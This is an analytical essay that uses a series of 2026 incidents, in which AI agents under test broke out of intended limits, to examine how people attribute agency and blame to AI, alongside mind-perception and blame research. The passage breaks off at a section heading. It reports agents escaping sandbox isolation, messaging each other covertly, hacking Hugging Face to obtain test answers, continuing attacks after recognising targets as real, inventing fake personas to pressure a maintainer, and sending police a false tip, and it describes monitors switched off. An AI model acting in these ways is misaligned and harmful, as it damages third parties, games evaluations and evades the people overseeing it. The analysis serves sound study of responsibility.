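# How attributing agency to AI shapes expert and public reactions to incidents

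## The 2026 containment incidents and what it means to call an AI an agent

Agency attribution is the judgment that something is an agent, meaning that it plans, pursues goals and controls what it does. People make this judgment about each other, about animals and, increasingly, about software. It matters when software does harm that nobody ordered, because some observers see an agent that misbehaved while others see a tool that its makers failed to secure. Psychologists have studied what leads people to each view and whom or what they then blame, mostly in experiments with invented stories. Some real cases came in 2026, when AI models under test at four companies and one government institute broke into computer systems, or acted on websites, that belonged to other people. These were containment incidents, events in which an AI system acts outside the environment or limits in which its operators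 meant to keep it.

### The Hugging Face case

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an intruder had got into part of its production infrastructure. In Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) the company wrote that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the attack "end to end", through more than 17,000 recorded events. It did not know whose system it was, and it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. (In the industry's usage an AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running code, over many steps without a person approving each one. The word carries no claim about minds, though readers may well hear one.)

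Five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own models had done it during an internal test of their hacking ability. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, the model must exploit a weakness in a piece of software and bring back hidden text, the "flag", as proof. Some tasks may have no known solution, and before the incident no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of them. The models were supposed to work inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no direct connection to the internet.

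OpenAI had deliberately loosened several safeguards to measure the most the models could do. It had reduced their trained tendency to refuse hacking requests and switched off the filters that block dangerous activity in its public products. It also did not run its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, on this test. OpenAI's later and fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), reports that the company's current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. It also reports that, in a follow-up evaluation, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's ordinary set-up and instructions.

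The trouble had started in May, when agents that were meant to work alone during training found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. One internal team saw some of this late that month. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had taken down an internal service, OpenAI opened a security incident and rebuilt the service, but those leading the response did not realize that agents had been using it as a message board. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents were back online and messaging each other again. From 10 July they worked their way into Hugging Face, where they expected to find the answers to the test. They divided up the work, and some described themselves as a "swarm". Of the tasks they discussed, 93% came from the 198 that no model had solved.

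In the written reasoning that OpenAI published from those days, one agent noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on for the sake of the goal. Another looked at the message board, called the activity "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Most of the agents already had the correct flag by cheating, but they had read the public description of the test and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

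Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but found no tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI reported somewhat more damage. Its agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, obtained limited private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. They also used four accounts on four other online services and gained administrator control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. The company noticed only on 19 July, when its security monitoring flagged unusual activity involving internal credentials. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

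### What the other developers disclosed

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. In each case, Anthropic had set the model a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. Anthropic had told the model in the prompt that this was a simulation without internet access, but the model did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that builds such tests for AI companies. The prompt also did not limit where Claude could look for the flag.

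The three models then behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, identified the company as real in its reasoning, and continued in all four of the runs concerned. It reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, where it stayed up for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it, including one belonging to a security company whose infrastructure the model then entered. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had noticed nothing.

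A fourth case, from January, came to light in August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems after it failed to abort its task. Anthropic disclosed the case in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, after a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

The incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was different because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran one cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorized actions that agents directed at the outside world, spread across 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst sequence, Mythos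 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several fake people to press the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm and insisted that no model had escaped, since it had allowed internet access. The episode still counts as a containment incident because the agents went past the limits AISI had intended, which were only partly written down. According to a statement of 4 August by OpenAI (2026), the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but gave no rules for using the internet. AISI also found that in some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to conclude that the task could not be solved within the limits.

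In the same statement, OpenAI disclosed another break-in, at Irregular, that looks almost identical to the Opus 4.7 case. In both cases, a fictional target had a real company's name, a connection that should have been closed was open, and the model attacked the real company's website.

Meta's case followed on 5 August. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, explained on American public radio that Meta's model had been instructed to hack test targets and hacked a real company. Meta attributed the open connection to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Reuters' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing, The Information reports* (2026) adds that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, changed the hacked company's internal systems. Meta said little, but a spokesperson promised "a full retrospective once we have all the facts", according to Osmonbekov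 (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*.

Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, again in a test run by Irregular. Heather Adkins, a security vice-president at Google, said the model mistook the three sites for part of the test and stopped each time it realised they were real (The Straits Times, *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, 2026). Gemini reportedly took no information (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026).

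The last case involved no hacking. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was assigned to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, it submitted an invented witness tip. Anthropic had forbidden logins, purchases, personal data and anything destructive, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's 9 October report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police system marked the tip as spam. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police were angry because Anthropic took two months to tell them.

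| Case | Date (disclosed) | Instruction | Human error | Model behaviour | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July (21 July) | Solve hacking tasks in a sandbox | Monitors not running; early signs missed | Got past isolation, pooled work, went looking for test answers | Private data and credentials exposed |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | January (September) | Capture the flag | Internet left open | Attacked real systems after failing to abort | Unauthorised access |
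| Claude Opus 4.7 | April or later (30 July) | Capture the flag | Internet left open; target shared a real firm's name | Saw that the firm was real and continued | Several hundred rows of data reached |
| Claude Mythos 5 | April or later (30 July) | Capture the flag | Internet left open | Published a malicious package | 15 systems ran it; one security firm entered |
| Claude research model | April or later (30 July) | Capture the flag | Internet left open | Broke into one firm, then stopped | One application compromised |
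| OpenAI model at Irregular | Not given (4 August) | Capture the flag | Internet left open; target shared a real site's name | Attacked the real site | That site's own data |
| AISI tests | 25–28 July (4 August) | Attack a simulated network | No rules for internet use; no live monitoring | Fake identities, attempted code insertion | None found |
| Meta Muse Spark 1.1 | Not given (5 August) | Hack test targets | Internet left open | Hacked a real firm | Internal systems reportedly changed |
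| Google Gemini | May (18 September) | Cybersecurity test | Internet left open | Entered three firms, then stopped | No data reportedly taken |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 July (9 October) | Invent and perform web tasks | Forms not ruled out | Sent police a false tip | Marked as spam |

The table makes the cases look more independent than they are. Seven of the ten rows trace to tests built by one firm, Irregular, and to the same kind of mistake. The Hugging Face case is the only one in which the models had to defeat the isolation themselves.

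### Three claims inside "the AI did it"

A headline that an AI hacked a company conflates three claims that a person can accept or reject separately: that the system acted autonomously, that it has a mind, and that it deserves blame.

Autonomy is the degree to which a system, rather than a person, chooses the goal or the means of an action. It doesn't require a mind, since a chess program picks its own moves and nobody supposes that it wants to win. In nearly all of the 2026 cases, people set the goal and the models chose the means. Anthropic found no evidence that its models had goals beyond the exercises it had given them, and AISI writes that nobody instructed its agent to deceive anyone and that the deception was a by-product of the task. Opus 4.7 had less autonomy than this. Anthropic told it to attack a company, and it attacked the wrong one. Some of the OpenAI agents had more, since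 they dropped their own tasks and began collecting access that might be useful to the group. The model that came closest to choosing its own goal was Haiku 4.5, a small model whose assignment was to think up tasks, and it did about the least damage of any. A system's autonomy was therefore a poor guide to how bad the incident was.

The claim about mind is harder to define. Psychologists mostly study it as mind perception, an observer's judgment that an entity has mental capacities. They usually measure perceived agency and perceived experience. Perceived agency is how far observers think an entity can plan, act on goals and control itself. Perceived experience is how far they think it can feel things such as pain or pleasure. Both describe what the observer believes, and someone can rate a system high on perceived agency and at zero on perceived experience. Anthropomorphism is the broader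 habit of describing or treating a non-human thing as if it had human traits.

The companies' statements are full of mental terms, nearly all of them about agency, such as "believed", "recognised" and "realised". Some of this is shorthand that engineers would find hard to avoid, but it can lead to overly strong claims, as it did in Anthropic's case. In July Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the simulation, and therefore called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment (its fit with what its developers intend). In September Anthropic took this back, writing that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

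Anthropic changed its mind after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and edited the evidence in front of it. When they made it clearer that the setting was real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm but went on attacking about as before. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the same model, shown single pieces of evidence without the history, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as recklessness combined with biased reasoning, in which the model read the evidence in whatever way let the task continue. That description still attributes agency to the model, of a less innocent kind, but it now rests on how the model behaved under altered conditions and not only on its own words. Even with full transcripts, AISI could not say when its agent understood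 that it was acting in the real world, and members of the public who judge the same models from a headline have far less evidence.

### Cause, blame and legal fault

A person can attribute both autonomy and some kind of mind to a model without blaming it. Blame is a moral judgment against a party for an outcome, while a causal judgment is an observer's view of how far someone or something brought the outcome about. Legal fault is the share of responsibility that a court assigns to a party the law can hold liable, which at present means people and organisations, not models.

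The Hugging Face case shows that agreement on what caused an incident doesn't settle who is to blame or legally at fault. No one disputes that OpenAI's models caused the breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, was lenient towards OpenAI, saying that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent". Legal fault remained unresolved. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint, and the incident was likely to raise questions about liability.

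In an August 2026 letter about the Meta incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) attributed "successful efforts" to gain internet access to the models, but criticized the industry's testing norms. The position that the models caused the incident and the companies are to blame is coherent, but the letter is imprecise about the causes. By the companies' accounts, getting online at Meta or Anthropic took no effort because someone had left the connection open.

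Better evidence about causation would not settle the matter either, because these outcomes had several causes. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended, which supports those who see a badly secured tool. But with the same kind of gap in containment, Opus 4.7 carried on and the research model stopped, so the model made a difference too. That difference may be smaller than it seems, because when Anthropic reran the research model from the same point, it continued the attack most of the time. Each camp can point to a condition without which the harm would have been smaller or absent, and experts who had read the same disclosures still reached opposite verdicts.

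In ordinary use, an AI product has a developer that builds the model, a deployer that offers it as a service, and a user who gives it instructions. In the 2026 tests, one or two organisations filled all these roles, with Irregular as an outside tester in between. No customer had typed a careless request, which makes the incidents simpler than most commercial accidents but also removes a party who could easily be blamed.

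### Kinds of evidence and how to read them

Four kinds of evidence bear on how people make these judgments. In a vignette experiment, researchers write a short story in several versions (a company calls its system "autonomous" in one and "a program" in another), give each participant one version at random, and ask who is to blame. Because assignment is random, a reliable difference between the groups must come from the wording. However, nobody has been harmed, and participants spend only a few minutes on the case. Mock juries, in which recruited people play jurors and return a verdict or an award, come closer to legal fault, but no real defendant pays. Recorded statements by experts and officials concern real events with real stakes, but they cannot show whether someone blamed the company because they saw the AI as a tool, or called it a tool because they already blamed the company. Surveys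 can show how common a view is, but not much about what produced it. Experiments often report their results as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual answers. A d of about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If people rate blame from 1 to 7 with a standard deviation of 1.5, these are shifts of 0.3 and 1.2 points. If the answers also follow a bell curve, the average person in the higher group sits above about 58% of the other group when d is 0.2 and about 79% when d is 0.8, so the groups overlap even when the effect is large. A result can also be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it, and still be tiny if the sample is big enough.

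## Theories of how people perceive minds and assign blame

Anyone who reads that AI agents broke into Hugging Face has to decide what sort of thing the agents are and whether such a thing can be at fault. Psychologists study these as separate judgments, using theories of mind perception for the first and theories of blame for the second.

### Two dimensions of mind, or one, or three

Most of this research relies on an account that comes from a web survey. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked visitors to compare pairs drawn from 13 characters, including a fetus, a baby, several adults, a dead woman, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, God and a robot called Kismet. Each visitor chose a question, such as which character was more capable of feeling pain, and answered it for all 78 possible pairs. Eighteen questions concerned mental capacities, and six concerned how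 people valued or would treat the characters. Visitors completed 2,399 surveys, about 100 per question.

The researchers then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together, and found two groups. They named the first Experience, which contained hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven other capacities. They named the second Agency, which contained self-control, morality, memory, planning, communication, thought and the ability to recognise emotions. God scored high on Agency and low on Experience.

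Gray and colleagues introduced Kismet as a "sociable" robot that answers people with its gaze, facial expression and babbling sounds. Respondents still gave it moderate agency and low experience, according to *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026). Banks and Li asked passers-by at places such as fairs, shopping venues and a museum to rate AI in general on similar items. The average ratings were 4.2 for agency and 2.3 for experience on a scale from 1 to 7. The two surveys used different scales, so the comparison is rough, but the arrival of language models doesn't seem to have changed the pattern much.

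The link to morality came from the other six questions. One asked which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death. Across the 13 characters, the answers correlated at 0.82 with agency and only 0.22 with experience (1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none). Another asked which character it would be more painful to harm, and those answers correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. Gray and colleagues concluded that perceived agency is linked to responsibility, and perceived experience to rights and protection. If that holds for an AI model that hacks, people would be expected to blame it to some extent and feel little need to spare it.

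This is weak evidence for a claim about blaming AI. Thirteen characters give only thirteen data points. Respondents also compared characters with each other, so they could judge a robot more deserving of punishment than a frog even if nearly all of them thought it silly to punish either. And the agency dimension includes the capacity to tell right from wrong, so measuring it comes close to asking whether a character can be guilty.

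Other researchers dispute the number of dimensions. Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, had students rate at least 40 entities, among them a rock, Siri and a human adult. A single dimension, from no mind to a highly developed one, accounted for 80 to 85% of the variation. The 2007 data also suggest one main dimension, since Experience accounted for 88% of the variation and Agency for only 8%. But Tzelios and colleagues used just 11 capacities across four studies, which makes any further dimensions hard to detect.

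Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, argue that the 2007 survey showed how people sort beings, because it had them compare, for example, a robot with a baby on one capacity. To learn how people sort capacities, Weisman and colleagues had most participants rate a single being, at first a robot or a beetle, on 40 of them. In all four studies, the capacities fell into the same three groups, which they called body (hunger, pain), heart (guilt, pride, telling right from wrong, self-restraint) and mind (remembering, seeing, working toward a goal). When they used the 2007 method, they found the same two dimensions as the original survey.

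*How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?* (Malle, 2019) also reports three dimensions, but with different boundaries. The old agency dimension split into "reality interaction", which covers perceiving, remembering and communicating, and "moral and mental regulation", which covers values, obligations, deliberate choice and planning.

The dispute matters for AI because the usual agency scale combines planning with self-control and conscience. A model that spends days breaking into another company's servers looks capable of pursuing a goal, but it may not look capable of restraint. Weisman's participants grouped goals and restraint separately, so people like them could think a model has goals but no conscience. In Malle's data, planning and conscience went together, so someone who attributed one to a model would tend to attribute the other. A high agency score for an AI therefore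 doesn't show that people think it should have known better.

### When people see a mind in a machine

The same person may see a mind in a machine on one day and not on another. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed in *On Seeing Human* (2007) that anthropomorphism depends on how readily the idea of a human comes to mind and seems to fit, how much a person wants to explain and predict the thing's behavior, and how much the person lacks human company.

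The wish to explain and predict bears most directly on incidents. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013) reviews the experiments on it. The more often people's computers malfunctioned, the more of a mind people attributed to them. That correlation alone could mean that people who talk to their computers also remember more crashes, but in three further studies, participants saw more mind in gadgets and robots that behaved unpredictably than in predictable ones. Offering participants money to predict a robot's behaviour also made them describe it in more human terms.

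Control also affected whether people attributed intentions to objects. Participants who moved marbles with an electromagnet rarely described the marbles as intending anything, while those who had no control over the magnet described them that way more often. In another experiment, people who lost money or got an unfair share in a game with an unknown partner were more likely to infer that the partner was an intentional agent rather than a mindless computer.

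A containment incident has nearly all of these features. The system did something unexpected, the result was bad, and the person reading about it has no control over it. The theory predicts that people will attribute more of a mind to a model after a break-in than before, even if they have learned nothing new about how it works. It also suggests that engineers should feel less need for mental language, because they can rerun a model and change its inputs. But the companies' own incident reports use mental terms, which doesn't support that prediction very well.

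Waytz and colleagues also found that people who had written about a robot or an alarm clock in human terms felt they understood it better, but the paper leaves open whether they did.

### Goal-talk as a way to predict behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that such talk could bring real understanding. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagines a player trying to predict a chess computer's next move. A player who knows the program can work out what it will do, which Dennett calls the design stance. In principle, a player could also take the physical stance and calculate the move from the electrical state of the hardware, though people mostly use this stance to explain breakdowns ("it isn't plugged in"). Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complex for their own designers to predict in either way. A player could still take the intentional stance, which means assuming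 that the machine has certain goals and information and asking what the most rational move would be.

Dennett justifies attributing beliefs to a machine on the grounds that doing so helps predict its behavior, whether or not the machine is conscious or belongs to the community of moral agents. In *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), for example, a thermostat turns off the boiler once it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough. By then, Dennett had also adopted the stronger position that any system whose behavior this strategy predicts reliably and in enough detail is a believer in the fullest sense. But this kind of belief still does not require feelings or imply guilt.

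On this view, observers should judge claims about the 2026 models' goals and beliefs by how well they predict behaviour, and such claims have had mixed success. Suppose that the OpenAI agents had the goal of passing the test and falsely believed that the grader would check how they had found the hidden text. That would explain why agents that already had the correct answer went on with the break-in, which otherwise looks pointless. Anthropic's claim that Claude had believed it was in a simulation fared worse. If Claude had believed this, it should have attacked less often as the evidence of a real target grew, but Anthropic's reruns mostly did not show this pattern.

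According to Dennett, when someone does something we did not expect, we first revise our idea of what they knew or wanted, and give up on their rationality only as a last resort. An observer can keep revising a model's supposed beliefs and goals in the same way indefinitely ("it must have thought that..."). Explanations based on goals then fit any incident afterwards without predicting it. A fair test of such an explanation has to specify the goal before examining the behaviour.

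Dennett also points out that people can switch stances when their role changes without contradicting themselves. It was reasonable for the security staff at Hugging Face to ask what the intruder was after and for the engineers at OpenAI to ask which monitors were off, and neither group had to decide whether a model can deserve blame.

### How people get from cause to blame

In the path model of blame, an observer arrives at blame through a short series of questions. After noticing that an event has violated a norm, the observer asks whether an agent caused it and, if so, whether the agent did so intentionally. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) sets out the full model, and Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) describe the steps in an earlier version.

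If the observer decides the act was intentional, they look at the agent's reasons. Blame is minimal if the reasons justify the act and maximal if they don't. If the observer decides it was unintentional, they ask whether the agent should have prevented the event (obligation), and then whether the agent could have (capacity). Observers blame a cyclist who accidentally knocks someone over only if she should have been looking and could have stopped. The order of the questions is part of the theory, because intention is irrelevant if no agent caused the event.

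Stafford (2015), in *Persuasive blame and third party blame*, notes that blame in this model always falls on an agent. People can be furious with a jammed printer, but on this theory they aren't blaming it. An observer who sees an AI model as a tool will therefore rule it out as a target of blame at the question about causation and look for a person or an organisation. According to *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, communities expect anyone who expresses blame to back it up, and the steps of the path model determine which evidence counts.

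Some psychologists doubt that people assign blame in such an orderly way. In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, Spellman argues that blame and causal judgment may influence each other as observers go back and forth over what would have happened otherwise. In *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, Niemi and Young (2014) point to cases that may be exceptions to the standard models.

The psychologist Mark Alicke proposed a less flattering account, the culpable control model, in 2000. In this model, observers also consider control by asking whether the person acted freely, whether the act caused the harm, and whether the person wanted or foresaw it. But they have usually already reacted with dislike of the person or dismay at the outcome, and they interpret the evidence on control to support that reaction. In Alicke's best-known experiment, participants read about a young man who crashes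 into another car while speeding home. They saw him as more of a cause of the crash when he was hurrying to hide cocaine from his parents than when he was hurrying to hide their anniversary present, although he drove the same way in both versions.

### Two verdicts on the Hugging Face break-in

The path model can take either OpenAI's models or OpenAI itself as the agent.

| Question | The models | OpenAI |
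|---|---|---|
| Did the event violate a norm? | Yes, it was a break-in | Yes, the same break-in |
| Did this agent cause it? | Yes, directly | Yes, by building the models and running the test |
| Did this agent intend it? | Yes, if a model can intend anything | No, although it loosened safeguards on purpose |
| What does the observer ask next? | Whether the reasons justified it | Whether OpenAI should and could have prevented it |
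| What is the likely answer? | No, the models wanted test answers | Yes to both |
| How much blame follows? | A great deal, if the observer gets this far | A good deal, for carelessness |

The two verdicts differ on the question of intention. The verdict on the models depends on whether the observer thinks software can intend something, and people may not have a settled view of this. In Weisman and colleagues' studies, "having intentions" was one of the few capacities that belonged about equally to body, heart and mind. An observer who thinks software can have intentions could cite the fact that the agents coordinated for days and that at least one carried on despite its own doubts about authorization.

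An observer who thinks that the models acted but did not intend the harm would instead ask whether they should and could have held back. OpenAI had weakened the models' tendency to refuse, which makes it harder to say that they could have held back. But one agent on the same test declined to join in, which suggests that they could.

Judging whether OpenAI is to blame requires no theory of AI minds. Few people would deny that a company testing its models' hacking skills has a duty to keep the hacking inside the test. OpenAI also seems to have had the capacity to do so, because there were early signs, which it missed, and it says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm in time. It needed only to have that monitoring running, not to predict this particular route, which probably nobody would have guessed.

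In the path model, observers judge each agent by its own conduct, so they can blame both the AI models and OpenAI heavily. The two amounts of blame do not have to add up to a fixed total.

Alicke's model suggests that many people will start with a verdict instead of working through the table from top to bottom. Someone who already distrusts OpenAI may call the models a tool because that leaves all the blame with the company. Someone who already fears AI may take the agents' description of themselves as a "swarm" as proof of intent. Both would still sound as if they had reasoned from the facts.

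### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap. We normally hold makers or operators responsible for a machine because they can control it, or at least predict what it will do. But a learning machine comes to act on rules that its makers did not write and cannot foresee, so Matthias argued that it would be unfair to hold them responsible. The machine cannot take responsibility either, so nobody can properly answer for the harm. *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* (Lima, Zhunis and colleagues, 2021) reports that some scholars consider this worry overstated, and others think that designers should take responsibility for their creations in advance.

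The Hugging Face case fits the argument badly. The agents' exact behaviour was hard to foresee, but OpenAI's failures were ordinary lapses in monitoring and follow-up. Claude Haiku 4.5's false murder tip fits a little better, because hardly anyone would have predicted it, but Anthropic could still have forbidden the model to submit forms. There would be a real gap only if a company took every reasonable precaution and its model still did harm.

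The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish described a different problem in 2019, the moral crumple zone. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human operator of a highly automated system can similarly protect the technology, by absorbing the blame for a failure the operator had little power to prevent. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

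Matthias made a claim about whom it is fair to hold responsible, while Elish described whom people actually hold responsible. Both could be right about the same accident if people blamed the operator even though nobody deserved blame.

The 2026 tests had no pilot or driver in the crumple zone. The closest candidates are the OpenAI staff who rebuilt the internal service in July without realising what the agents had used it for. Irregular, which Meta held responsible for the open connection, is a weaker example because someone in a crumple zone lacks control over what went wrong. If Meta's account is right, Irregular had that control.

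### Three predictions about the blame left for people

These theories differ on how blaming the AI affects the blame that observers assign to the people involved. Suppose that one group reads about a harmful incident in which a company used "a program", and rates the company's blame at 70 out of 100. A second group reads the same story with the system described as "an autonomous agent", and gives the AI 40 points more blame than the first group did. The second group's rating of the company could be lower than 70, higher than 70 or the same.

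Blame on the company should fall if people treat the AI's decision as an intervening choice. The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observed that people tend to pick out free and deliberate human actions as the causes of events (recounted in Carro and Lagnado, 2026, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*). If observers extend this habit to a model that decides to break into a server, the company's earlier decisions will seem less like causes. Blame could also fall under the path model, where it depends partly on the capacity to prevent harm. A company may seem less able to prevent harm by a system with its own plans. The responsibility gap predicts the same thing if it describes how ordinary people think, and not only what philosophers should conclude.

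Blame for the company should rise if the system's autonomy increases the company's obligations. People expect more care from the owner of a wolf than from the owner of a spaniel, and they might also expect more from a company whose system can choose its own methods. Alicke's model gives another reason to expect more blame, because alarm at a scheming machine could easily turn into anger at whoever built it.

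It should stay at 70 if people judge each party on its own conduct, as the simplest reading of the path model implies, because the monitors at OpenAI were off whether or not the models intended anything.

An experiment can tell these predictions apart only if it changes the description of the AI, keeps the facts of the story the same, and lets people rate each party separately. If participants must divide 100 points of blame between an AI and a company, every point given to the AI is taken from the company, so the method itself makes the company's blame fall. The prediction of no change is the hardest to confirm, since a small study can easily miss a real shift.

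The answer may also depend on which person or company the researchers ask about. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer to a story about an AI and its user, participants saw the user, but not the AI, as less of a cause. Blaming an AI might likewise reduce blame for its user but not for its developer, and a study with only one human party in the story could not detect this difference.

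## Experiments on describing AI as autonomous, sentient or humanlike

A newspaper can call the same system an autonomous agent or faulty software. If that choice affects whom readers blame, it probably does so by changing what they think the system is. Several research teams have tested for this change in beliefs by giving people different descriptions of an AI and asking how much of a mind it has, how dangerous AI is, or what governments should ban.

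### An assistant called Corion

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, tried to separate two ideas that stories about AI usually mix: autonomy, which they define as the capacity to govern oneself, and sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. They began with three pilot studies of 374 American adults, partly to find out what the words mean to laypeople. Participants associated autonomy with independence, decision-making and control. They associated sentience with feelings and awareness, but also with free will and humanlike intelligence, so many people already think of a sentient machine as partly autonomous.

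In the four main experiments, 2,702 American adults read about Corion, an invented "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. Experiment 1 had 254 participants. About half read seven statements that described Corion as autonomous (it can turn itself on at any time and acts independently of others), and the rest read seven matching statements that denied this. Each version ended with an example about a cool breeze. The autonomous Corion turned itself on when the room cooled, stopped its calculations and spent a long time reading about wind and heat. The non-autonomous Corion stayed off until someone turned it on for a new calculation.

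Experiment 2 did the same for sentience with 256 new participants. In one version, Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed content for a long time, and in the other it felt nothing. In both experiments, all participants then read about a working day on which Corion was blamed for a mistake and had to work overtime while its colleagues could stop.

Participants rated Corion's autonomy, sentience and mind from 0 to 100. The mind scale combined thinking (perceived agency) and feeling (perceived experience). Participants also answered questions about AI in general, on scales from 1 to 7, about whether AIs deserve respect and fairness, whether AIs may harm people, including future generations, and whether to ban advanced developments such as AI-enhanced humans.

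The autonomous description raised mind perception by about 28 points (d = 1.47) and the sentient one by about 45 (d = 2.14). These effects are very large by the standards of psychology, but they partly reflect whether participants had read the description. Someone who has just read that Corion has moods will probably say yes when asked whether it has feelings. The two versions also differed more than honest descriptions of a real product would, since one Corion acted "completely independently" and the other could never turn itself on.

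People who are told that a machine is autonomous tend to infer that it is also sentient, and vice versa. The autonomy description mentioned goals and independence but not feelings, yet it raised ratings of Corion's sentience by about 30 points (d = 1.30). The sentience description raised perceived autonomy by about 37 points (d = 1.64).

The descriptions changed fear of AI much less. Describing AI as autonomous raised perceived harm by about half a point on the seven-point scale (d = 0.28), as did describing it as sentient (d = 0.32). Support for bans rose after the sentience description (d = 0.30), but the rise after the autonomy description (d = 0.12) was not statistically significant. The autonomy description also made people somewhat more willing to say that AIs deserve decent treatment (d = 0.44).

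Experiment 3 (741 participants) and Experiment 4 (1,451) combined the descriptions, presenting Corion as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The table gives the main effects as d. The values for Experiments 3 and 4 are approximate conversions from the published test statistics.

| Description | Experiment | Mind perception | Perceived harm | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1.47 | 0.28 | 0.12, not significant |
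| Autonomous | 3 | 0.82 | 0.24 | Not significant |
| Autonomous | 4 | 0.71 | 0.11 | Not significant |
| Sentient | 2 | 2.14 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Sentient | 3 | 2.49 | Not significant | −0.15 |
| Sentient | 4 | 1.97 | Not significant | Not significant |

When participants had explicit information about both autonomy and sentience, they inferred one from the other much less. The effect of autonomy on perceived sentience fell from 1.30 to about 0.25, and the effect of sentience on perceived autonomy fell from 1.64 to a little over 0.4. A sentence saying that a system has no feelings may therefore do much to keep people from inferring that it has them, at least for the few minutes an experiment lasts.

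Pauketat and colleagues conclude that autonomy raises perceived threat more than sentience does. Autonomy raised perceived harm in all three experiments that varied it, while sentience did so in only one of three. They suggest that the sentient Corion in Experiment 2 seemed threatening because readers assumed it was also autonomous. In the later experiments, readers learned from the text whether it was autonomous, and sentience alone no longer made it seem threatening.

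This explanation is sensible, but the evidence that autonomy is more threatening than sentience is weak. When the researchers tested each description alone, sentience had a slightly larger effect. In Experiment 4, the largest of the four, the autonomy effect shrank to about 0.11 and was only just significant (p = 0.043). The pooled analysis of all four experiments found a larger effect for sentience (d = 0.90) than for autonomy (d = 0.70), but it doesn't settle the question because it averaged seven outcomes, most of them about mind and moral treatment.

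### Why support for bans barely moved

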